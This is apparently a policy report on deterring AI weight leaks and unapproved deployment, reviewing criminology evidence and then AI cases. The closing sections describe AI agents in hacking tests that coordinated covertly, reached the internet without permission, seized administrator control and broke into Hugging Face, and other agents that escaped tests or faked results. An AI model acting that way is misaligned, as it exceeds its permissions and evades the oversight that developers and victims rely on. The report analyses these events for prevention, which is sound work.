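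At a rate of 10%, the first year counts as 0.91 of a year and the twentieth as only 0.15.

A 5% chance of 20 years and a 50% chance of 2 years both equal one expected year in prison, but after discounting at 10%, the first is equivalent to about 0.43 years and the second to about 0.87. The table shows how the result depends on the discount rate. The last column gives the increase in burden when a sentence doubles from 10 years to 20.

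| Discount rate | 5% chance of 20 years | 50% chance of 2 years | Effect of doubling 10 years to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +100% |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.96 | +74% |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.87 | +39% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.56 | +2% |

The bottom row could come closest to describing the people in most of these studies. In Lee and McCrary's model of offending over time, the tiny response at age 18 fits people with very short time horizons, who see little difference between a long sentence and a short one.

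Discounting also offers an alternative to Becker's inference that offenders on balance like risk. They could instead dislike risk and simply be impatient.

A second reason is that people rarely know what the penalties are. In a study published in 2005, Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large American counties and compared their beliefs about punishment with the actual figures for their counties. They found almost no relationship between the two. A legislature that doubles a sentence may therefore not change the punishment people expect. This could also help explain the Italian result, because all the released prisoners had a personal reason to know exactly how much extra time they risked.

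Harsher penalties can also make conviction less likely. Officials may resist a punishment they find extreme. Roodman quotes the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, who noted that British courts of the late eighteenth century often passed death sentences that were seldom carried out. Defendants also fight harder. *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb* (Iyengar 2008) reports that the share of California cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10% after the three-strikes law. Lawyers and judges told Iyengar that defendants facing a third strike saw little point in pleading guilty.

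A relatively small drop in the chance of conviction can cancel the deterrent benefit of a longer sentence. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 adds 39% to its burden. If the harsher law also reduced the chance of conviction from 50% to 36%, the threat would be no stronger than before.

### When a worse offence costs nothing extra

Long sentences for lesser offences can also weaken the deterrent against worse ones. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, the thief might as well steal $5,000. Penalties have to rise with the harm done, so that someone who has decided to offend still has a reason to choose the less harmful offence. Stigler called this marginal deterrence. He was responding to Becker's case for rare but very severe punishments, which leave little room to punish more harmful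 offences more severely.

Under three-strikes laws, a robber with two strikes could face a sentence close to the one for murder, so killing a witness might add little to the sentence while reducing the chance of being caught. *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. It found that the laws, which 24 states passed between 1993 and 1995, were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. It found little evidence that other crimes fell to compensate. UPI (2002) reported that criminologists in Alabama later compared cities and got similar results, with a long-run rise of 16–24%.

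A small increase in the share of violent crimes that end in a killing could produce an effect this large. Marvell and Moody calculate that if the laws led to one extra killing per thousand violent crimes, homicides would rise by about 17%, because there are only about six homicides per thousand other violent crimes.

But there are reasons for doubt. The economist Steven Shavell observed that a murder brings a much larger police investigation than a robbery, so a robber who kills a witness may be more likely to be caught. If so, the robber would have good reason not to kill even if the sentences were equal. The rise also appeared in almost all of the 24 states, including many that sentenced very few people under their laws. Marvell and Moody reply that criminals may have feared the laws without knowing how rarely courts applied them. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if something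 else had kept homicides higher in those states.

Iyengar reported a similar pattern among individual offenders in three Californian cities. Those eligible for a third strike committed fewer crimes but were 9 percentage points more likely to commit violent ones. This finding is hard to rely on because Iyengar assumed that any felony after a first serious conviction counted as another strike. Roodman points out that the text of the law counts only serious or violent felonies. If Roodman is right, the people Iyengar compared often faced the same sentence.

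The logic applies to AI more reliably than the statistics do. Suppose an engineer has secretly given a copy of a banned model to one researcher outside the company, and then learns that investigators are looking into it. The damage is still limited, because the researcher might return or delete the files. But if the engineer already expects the maximum sentence, putting the weights on a public file-sharing network would not increase the punishment. Shavell's point is little help here, because the extra investigators that publication would attract would deter only someone who still hopes to escape notice.

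Judges can avoid this result under a maximum sentence by giving the engineer who stops at one copy much less than 20 years. California's law was more likely to produce it because it required at least 25 years to life for a third strike. But the Sanders-Casar bill sets the same maximum for possessing a banned system as for deploying one. A lower maximum for possession, or a guaranteed reduction for someone who helps recover the files, would give the engineer a reason to stop.

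### Whether AI staff would respond differently

Nearly everyone in these studies had already been arrested or imprisoned, and many were young. Engineers at AI developers are educated, well paid and used to planning years ahead. They may therefore take a long sentence more seriously, and some of the evidence supports this.

The later years of a long sentence deter patient people more. At a discount rate of 3%, doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 adds 74% to its burden, nearly twice as much as at 10%. Employers could also tell each engineer with access to the weights exactly what the legal penalty is, which would partly recreate the conditions of the Italian pardon, where severity had its largest effect. Deterring a leaker would also prevent a leak, whereas deterring a drug dealer mostly creates an opening for another dealer.

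However, the same traits make the existing penalties more effective, so longer sentences add less deterrence. Lee and McCrary studied people with an arrest record partly because people who would almost never commit a serious crime cannot become much more law-abiding. Most engineers are presumably similarly unlikely to leak weights. The few who would leak them have considered losing their jobs and spending several years in prison, and have not been deterred. Some of them expect not to be caught, so a longer sentence would make little difference to them.

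Lengthening a sentence also matters less to someone who would lose a career if convicted. If losing the career is again as bad as three years in prison, served immediately, then at a discount rate of 10%, doubling the sentence from 10 years to 20 makes conviction only 26% worse overall, compared with 39% for someone with no career to lose.

Research on white-collar offenders does not settle whether educated people are unusually responsive to prison. Weisburd and colleagues followed people convicted of white-collar crimes in American federal courts for about ten years, and found that those who went to prison were about as likely to reoffend as similar offenders who did not. This suggests educated offenders are not unusually responsive. But the study measures the effect of having been punished, which matters little for weight releases, and does not show how many of the offenders' colleagues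 the threat of prison deterred.

Wealthier defendants are also better able to fight a charge. Marvell and Moody, citing research on antitrust cases and other work, say that offenders spend more to avoid conviction when penalties rise. An engineer facing 20 years would have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers, who could contest a charge of leaking weights on many grounds, from the meaning of economic benefit in trade secrets law to the First Amendment.

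Severity probably matters somewhat more to AI staff than to the people in these studies. An elasticity stronger than California's −0.12 is plausible for engineers who know the penalty and plan ahead. The Italian figure of −0.74 seems too optimistic, since it describes people who had just left prison and knew what going back would be like. Even for someone with a discount rate of 3% and no career to lose, a 50% chance of 2 years in prison is a stronger threat than a 5% chance of 20 years.

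## How much a higher and faster chance of being caught deters

Research on police patrols, audits and taxes mostly supports the idea that people break fewer rules when they are more likely to be caught. The evidence that faster punishment deters people is much weaker. Surveys of office workers do not clearly show that the chance of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

### Why the arrest matters more than the verdict

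Nagin now thinks Beccaria's long-repeated principle that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment is too broad. Nearly all the good evidence concerns the chance of being caught. Hardly any of it tests whether prosecuting or imprisoning a larger share of the people already caught would deter others. The research therefore does not support mandatory minimum sentences, even though they make prison more certain after a conviction.

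Informal sanctions begin when an offender is caught, which helps explain why the first link could matter most. If each of the four steps from noticing a leak to convicting the leaker again has a 60% chance of success, investigators identify 36% of all leakers and courts convict 13%. For a researcher who would lose a career if identified, a loss as bad as three years in prison, and serve two years if convicted, the expected penalty is equivalent to about 1.34 years in prison. Raising the share of defendants convicted from 60% to 90% would increase that penalty by 10%, while raising the share of noticed leaks that investigators trace from 60% to 90% would increase it by 50%.

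The chance of being caught deters people only if being caught leads to something unpleasant. Nagin draws this lesson from the experiment on unpaid fines, in which the near-certain consequence was a short time in jail.

### Guards in Buenos Aires

It is hard to show that police deter crime, because cities with more crime hire more officers, and a simple comparison can therefore make police look ineffective. Other comparisons can show deterrence where there is none. Many studies in the 1960s and 1970s measured the certainty of punishment by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes, and Durlauf and Nagin explain that bad record-keeping can make this measure show a false deterrent effect. If one city's police record only half of its crimes, its crime rate looks half as high as it is and punishment looks twice as certain.

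Researchers got around the first problem by studying police guards posted after a terrorist attack. In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted round-the-clock police guards at Jewish and Muslim institutions across Argentina. It chose the sites because terrorists might attack them, not because thieves were active there. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) counted car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods of the city from April to December. Thirty-seven of the blocks contained a guarded building.

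Before the attack, the blocks that were later guarded had about as many car thefts as the others. Afterwards, the guards were associated with 0.081 fewer thefts per block per month, a reduction of about 75% from the average of 0.108 on blocks more than two blocks from a guard. Arrests cannot explain this difference, because jailing a thief prevents him from stealing cars on guarded and unguarded blocks alike.

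Over the whole period, a guard had no detectable effect on car thefts even one block away. Thefts there did fall in August, the first month, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky speculate that thieves had not yet realised that the guards could not leave their posts. If so, the guards briefly deterred thieves they could not have caught. Guarding a block cost about $3,428 a month in wages and prevented the theft of about $680 worth of cars.

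The thieves may have moved to nearby unguarded blocks. Donohue, Ho and Leahy, in a reanalysis also called *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, separated unguarded blocks within three blocks of a guard from those farther away, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical records of theft before the attack. Thefts on guarded blocks did not differ significantly from thefts on the distant blocks, but thefts on nearby unguarded blocks rose by about 0.06 a month. The original study had used many of those nearby blocks for comparison, so a rise in thefts there would have looked like a fall on guarded blocks.

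But the reanalysis had little chance of finding a large deterrent effect. Only 21 guarded blocks had suitable matches, and 15 of those had no recorded thefts in the months before the attack, so there was little for a guard to prevent. Donohue and colleagues say the data do not support firm conclusions. The 75% figure is probably best read as an upper limit.

Other studies make it likely that some of the effect was real. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, which Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the city's highest-crime addresses and junctions. Calls about crime fell by 6–13% compared with similar places that got no extra patrols. A review of nine such evaluations found significant reductions in seven and no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

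Nagin argues that police can deter crime as sentinels, by being present where it might happen, or as apprehension agents, by finding offenders afterwards. The evidence for the sentinel role is much stronger. Nagin doubts that better investigations materially raise the risk of being caught, and found little strong evidence that catching more offenders deters others.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter leaks by tracing them. The kind of crime a leak resembles also matters. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Police on the street cannot see fraud or an engineer copying files, so studies of people who handle money and records are a better guide to leaks than studies of patrols.

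### Audits and automatic records

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes one of the largest experiments of this kind, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Local officials could steal by billing for materials they never bought or for work that villagers did for free. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, some villages, chosen at random, were told that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads, priced the materials and compared the likely cost with what the village had reported spending.

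About 27.7% of the spending on the main road materials and labour was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages where officials expected one. The estimated reduction varied with the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit.

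The main consequence of being caught was public exposure rather than prison, which fits Nagin's view of apprehension. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, but auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, in front of neighbours and voters. In villages whose head faced re-election within two years, an audit cut the share of spending that went missing to about 6%.

Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, partly because audits do not always detect theft. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and would rarely have led to a conviction. Officials also responded by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

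Raising the chance of an audit 25-fold cut the missing money by about 30%, an elasticity of only about −0.11, which is almost the same as the estimate for longer sentences in California. Di Tella and Schargrodsky put the elasticity of car theft with respect to police presence at between −0.17 and −0.33, which is not dramatically larger. None of these figures measures the chance of punishment directly, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the advantage of certainty may lie in how far it can be raised, rather than in a stronger response to each 1% increase. The chance of being caught is often so low that a government or company can multiply it many times over, whereas nobody can make a 10-year sentence 25 times longer.

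Danish taxpayers hid very little income when detection was close to automatic. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits showed that people hid about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the authority, compared with around 40% of the income that nobody else reported.

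Danes evaded tax when they could, so they do not seem to have been unusually honest. If an employee understates a salary, a computer finds the mismatch with the employer's report without an auditor. However, the experiment did not randomly assign which income others reported, so some of the gap in evasion could reflect differences between wage earners and the self-employed, who have more income that only they report.

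The randomized part of the experiment supports the same explanation. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters warning of an audit. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, and a letter announcing a certain audit had a larger effect than one announcing a 50% chance. Neither letter changed how much people declared of the income reported by third parties, because there was almost no evasion to deter.

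Third-party reporting works only if the third party is independent. An employer who pays in cash and reports nothing can help a worker evade tax. Similarly, an AI developer's records of who copied which files are useful only if the person copying the files cannot edit the records.

### Whether speed adds anything

The best-known case for quick punishment comes from Hawaii. In 2004 a judge there began a programme called HOPE for people on probation, who serve their sentences in the community under conditions such as staying off drugs. Under ordinary probation, officers often overlooked many violations before a court sent someone to prison for years. In HOPE, the judge warned people at the start that every violation would send them to jail almost immediately, usually for a few days. Frequent random drug tests made violations hard to hide.

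Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman evaluated HOPE in 2009 with a randomized trial of 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21% of HOPE participants for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. HOPE participants also failed far fewer drug tests. Many American courts copied the model under the slogan "swift, certain and fair".

The federal government then paid for a larger test, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or to ordinary probation. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports that arrests for new crimes were largely similar in the two groups. At two of the sites, courts revoked probation more often under HOPE. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that the programme was unlikely to offer better outcomes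 at lower cost for most probationers with a moderate or high risk of reoffending.

Poor execution probably doesn't explain the failed replication, because the evaluators rated the four sites' work as very good to excellent. The Marron Institute at New York University, where Hawken later worked, conceded that the findings were "not especially favorable". A separate trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no benefit. Hawaii's ordinary probation may have been so lax that almost any consistent supervision would have improved on it, or the judge who invented the programme may have been unusually good at running it. In either case, swift and certain punishment does not work in every court that adopts it.

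These trials cannot isolate the effect of speed, because HOPE also made punishment more certain, less severe and easier to predict. Their failure is evidence against the combination of these changes. It is also a reason for caution about the effect of certainty, since frequent testing and reliable sanctions did not reduce new crimes at the four sites. However, drug tests do not detect crimes such as burglary, so the chance of being caught for most new crimes had hardly changed.

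Programmes like HOPE also rely partly on people learning from their own punishments, and a person who has released a model's weights may never have a second opportunity to offend. For this offence, speed matters mainly because people discount punishments that come later. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying the company's files in May 2022, and the jury convicted him in January 2026. For someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a prison term that began three years sooner would weigh 33% more, which is about the same as raising the chance of conviction from 50% to 67%. At a discount rate of 3%, it would weigh 9% more. Courts could hardly save three years without cutting into the defendant's time to prepare a case.

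An employer can suspend an engineer on the day it discovers a violation. A fast response is more likely to matter for small violations that people repeat, such as running an unapproved model on an internal tool. Someone who does this for months without a response may reasonably conclude that nobody minds.

### What office workers say they would do

Thieves, village officials and probationers are not much like AI engineers. Information security researchers have tried to study a more similar group, ordinary employees who misuse their employers' computers. Most of this research uses questionnaires because companies rarely let outsiders see records of real misuse.

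A typical survey describes an employee who breaks a rule, for example by looking up confidential data out of curiosity. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do the same, how likely the employee would be to get caught, and how serious the consequences would be. The researchers then test whether people who expect more certain or more severe sanctions are less willing to break the rule. Such surveys measure perceived risk directly, which studies of police numbers cannot do.

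John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies for *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*. The perceived severity of sanctions reduced people's stated willingness to misuse computers more than the perceived certainty did, whereas deterrence research usually finds that certainty matters more. People who knew about their company's security policies, training and monitoring tended to expect stronger sanctions, and the effect of those expectations varied with how wrong they thought the misuse was.

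This conflicts less with the research on prison sentences than it seems to. In an office, a more severe sanction may mean dismissal instead of a reprimand, a large step up from a mild penalty. If Nagin is right about diminishing returns, severity should matter most when penalties are mild. The survey doesn't show whether an engineer who already expects to lose a career and spend 10 years in prison would be deterred by 20. Staff may also have seen the chance of detection as similar across the companies, in which case it could not explain why some were more willing to break the rules.

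Sanctions may matter less than the excuses people make to themselves. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that young delinquents mostly accept society's rules but break them by finding reasons why the rules do not apply this time, which they called neutralization. In *Neutralization* (2010), Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance tested the idea on more than a thousand administrative staff at Finnish organisations, using scenarios about everyday lapses such as sharing a password. The table lists the six kinds of excuse they asked about, with invented examples set at an AI developer.

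| Excuse | What an engineer might think |
|---|---|
| Necessity | "The deadline leaves no time for the approval process." |
| Higher loyalty | "My team needs this model more than the company needs the rule." |
| Condemning the rule-makers | "Management ignores its own safety policy." |
| Good deeds in credit | "After three years of weekends here, I'm owed one exception." |
| Denial of injury | "A better model will be public in six months anyway." |
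| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody told me that this counted as deployment." |

Employees who accepted such excuses were much more willing to break the rules. Once Siponen and Vance took the excuses into account, formal sanctions, informal sanctions and shame had no significant effect.

This evidence does not show that sanctions do nothing. Someone who already shares passwords has good reason to agree that sharing them harms nobody, so the willingness to share may produce the excuse. People also report their excuses and their willingness on the same questionnaire, and those who like to seem consistent will make the two answers match. Few people expect severe punishment for leaving a password on a colleague's desk, and excuses could easily outweigh sanctions when the threat is this weak.

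*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Simon Trang and Alfred Benedikt Brendel, 2019) found that sanctions have an overall effect, and that deterrence theory predicts malicious violations better than careless or convenient ones. This is mildly encouraging for deterring weight releases, which are deliberate. The effect was stronger in countries where people are more accepting of hierarchy and less comfortable with uncertainty.

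All these findings depend on whether people do what they say they would do. Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between surveys that used scenarios and surveys that asked about specific behaviour in other ways. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who hides misuse from an employer may also hide it from a researcher. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that changed people's intentions on subjects such as exercise and smoking, and found that behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions did.

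The gap may be wider for a serious offence. An employee has probably shared a password before, and so can imagine doing it. But few engineers calmly filling in a questionnaire can predict what they would do after months of conflict with their managers, and those who are planning a leak will not say so. The surveys also record beliefs and intentions at one moment, so they cannot show what would happen if a company made detection more likely.

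### How well the ranking applies to skilled staff

Two studies of real employees help fill that gap. In 2002, Nagin and three colleagues, including the economist James Rebitzer, published a field experiment at a company whose telephone fundraisers could earn more by reporting pledges that donors had not made. The company called some donors back to check their pledges, and varied how much of this checking its staff could notice. Many employees cheated more when they seemed less likely to be caught. A substantial share did not respond to the change, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

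In 2015 Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. Measurable theft fell by about 22%, mainly because existing waiters changed their behavior rather than because dishonest ones left. The waiters didn't have the skills or pay of AI engineers, but they had jobs to lose and an employer monitoring them, so they are a closer comparison than car thieves.

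In the review *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) ranks certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by speed and then severity, but adds that the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, how risky people thought drug use was accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much they used. Drug users are again an imperfect comparison, and Tyler notes that deterrence works better for crimes with an economic motive than for impulsive or expressive ones. The economic group would include an engineer who sells model weights, but might not include one who posts them in anger or protest.

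The ranking probably holds for skilled staff who already face a serious penalty, because being identified would end their careers whatever the sentence. It is much less reliable for violations that now carry little or no penalty. Certain detection followed by a mild reprimand may deter nobody, and the survey by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta suggests that a company could deter more of these violations by raising the penalty than by improving detection.

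The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the earlier example, 1,000 people with access to a dangerous model had about a 63% chance of at least one leak in a year. If better monitoring cut each person's chance of leaking by 30%, the same reduction that audits achieved for missing money in Indonesia, the chance of at least one leak would fall to about 50%. The 75% reduction found in Buenos Aires would still leave it at 22%. Doubling the sentence would lower it only from 63% to about 60% at the California elasticity, so monitoring looks like the better option, though it would not be sufficient on its own.

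Part of the benefit depends on telling people about the monitoring. The Danish letters and the Indonesian announcements both changed behaviour before any auditor arrived. In Indonesia, Olken had auditors make an early visit to one village in each subdistrict chosen for audits, to show the others that the threat was real. The effect of publicity tends to wear off without enforcement. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised the risk of being stopped was still low. Tyler's review also cites an estimate that a risk of punishment below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. The exact threshold is doubtful, but adding a few percentage points to a very small chance of punishment may achieve nothing.

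AI developers would find it especially hard to bluff about their monitoring, because some of their engineers build and maintain the logging systems and know which transfers the logs miss. An announcement could lower those engineers' estimate of the risk of being caught if it revealed that the company watched fewer routes than they had assumed. A company might do better to announce that it records and reviews access to weights, demonstrate that it does so, and keep the exact triggers secret. No published experiment has tested this on AI staff. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on insider risk, observe that many established practices in personnel security are supported by only limited evidence, so developers cannot assume that the methods banks or intelligence agencies use are proven.

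## Whether a violation at an AI developer would be detected and traced

No court seems to have punished anyone for leaking an AI model's weights or for letting a model escape from a test. In some of the known cases nobody has publicly identified the person responsible, and in others it is unclear whether any individual broke a law.

For an offender to be punished, somebody has to notice the violation, investigators have to trace it to that person, and a court or employer has to impose a penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 50%. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The table shows how this result changes when one or two of the chances rise by 20 percentage points.

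| Improvement | Noticed | Traced | Punished | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Better noticing | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| Better tracing | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Surer punishment | 50% | 40% | 70% | 14% |
| Better noticing and tracing | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |

An extra 20 points adds most at the weakest link, which is tracing in this example. Tracing is probably also the cheapest link to strengthen, because a developer can give everyone with access to the weights a separate login and keep the access log where none of them can edit it. Noticing violations costs more, because staff have to investigate every alert at any hour, and most alerts are false alarms. The chance of punishment depends largely on legislators, prosecutors and courts, which a developer doesn't control.

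The same log can also help detect violations, because software can search it for unusual copying. If one investment improved both detection and tracing, the chance of punishment would rise to 21%, still below the 30% threshold that Tyler's review cites. But investigators would identify 42% of offenders, and the company could dismiss them without waiting for a court.

### Leaked and stolen weights

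In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down and said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. It has never publicly named the leaker, and no criminal charge has become public. That June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who later sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act, wrote to Meta criticising its weak protection of the model.

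The French developer Mistral had more success with tracing. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unfamiliar model to Hugging Face. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company did not name the employee or announce any legal action.

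Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer can make one by slightly changing some of the numbers in each recipient's copy and recording which pattern went to whom. Mensch did not say whether the watermark was how Mistral identified the customer. A watermark is less useful against a developer's own engineers if they all work from the same master copy, unless the system marks each new copy differently.

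Neither company had much reason to pursue the leaker. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and it published the next version itself in July 2023. Their leniency is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to the leak of a model it considered too dangerous to release. But an engineer who looks for precedents will find two famous leaks and no known punishment, which may make leaking seem less risky.

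These leaks were easy to notice because the leakers published the files. Someone who sold weights to a competitor or a foreign government would keep quiet, and noticing the theft would become the step most likely to fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This presumably excludes LLaMA, because Meta had chosen to share it. A year later there still seems to be no confirmed case. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six China-based companies of copying the capabilities of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly did so by querying the models on a huge scale, which does not require the weights.

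The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice a theft, and few incident-reporting duties would force it to disclose one that caused no injury. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes securing weights against the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic has acknowledged that its current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The clearest example is an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. The worked example's 50% chance of noticing may be far too high for this kind of offender.

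### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited it to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. A small group in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access the same day. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where to find the model partly from leaked information about the company's past practices.

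The group had access for about two weeks, and still had it when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic then said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. This wording suggests that the company heard about the access from outside, although it may already have had suspicions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* similarly describes the route through the vendors' system. No consequences for the contractor or the others have become public.

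The group used the model on Anthropic's systems and apparently never had the weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew about it. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and ordinary use by people with a contractor's access is hard to distinguish from permitted use. The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

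Tracing the access should have been easier than noticing it, since a vendor's records could show whose account the group used. If the contractor had no permission to enter the part of the system that held Mythos, entering it could violate computer fraud law. A prosecutor might then have a stronger case than the one against the police sergeant in *Van Buren*, who was entitled to use the database he searched.

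### Deployment without approval

Outsiders can see that a company has publicly launched a model, but they usually can't see whether the right people approved it. Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India in 2022 became public only years later. Once investigators have access to the company's messages and meeting records, they can trace a violation comparatively easily, because a launch takes many people and somebody has to authorise it.

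Unapproved internal use is much harder for outsiders to notice. Delaney and colleagues report that developers commonly use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months. During such a period, a regulator would depend on reports from the company or on an employee who spoke up. An engineer who connects the model to an internal tool without telling anyone may escape the company's notice too. The company could detect this more easily if every request to the model had to pass through one central, logged system.

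### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, each a separate running copy of a model. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

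| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information does not reach the leaders who later handle the July outage |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity on the research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
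| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes an internal service; staff find that someone or something has taken administrator control of it | Staff shut the service down and block the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
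| July 19 | An alert reveals a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| July 20 | Staff find stolen Hugging Face credentials that match the ones used in the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion within days. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests nine days after the attack began, and only because agents had also broken into OpenAI. Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, since the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation.

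OpenAI had warning signs. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly traced it to the test. But the people who handled the alert and the outage did not know everything the team in May had seen, so each event looked less serious than it was. Another alarm may help little when detecting a problem depends on several people sharing what they know.

The company also had software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made the software better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts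 on it, and nobody did in June. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face's systems as early as May 13, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). OpenAI's public account had not fully described this activity. Researchers who reviewed it found no evidence that it had led to a breach at the time.

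Anthropic took even longer than OpenAI to notice its own breaches. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the earliest dated from April and that the company found them only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges more than 80 escapes at that company, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These counts use different definitions, and they include only detected breaches, so they can't be used to work out what share goes unnoticed.

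Tracing a breach to a company is much easier than tracing it to a person. OpenAI's report attributes decisions to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" and names nobody. Several decisions contributed to the breach, including letting the June test continue, restarting tests in July and leaving the reasoning monitors off. It isn't obvious that any of these decisions was reckless given what the people who made them knew at the time. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting one. Such rules would make it easier to hold somebody responsible for the next breach, if the company also records each decision.

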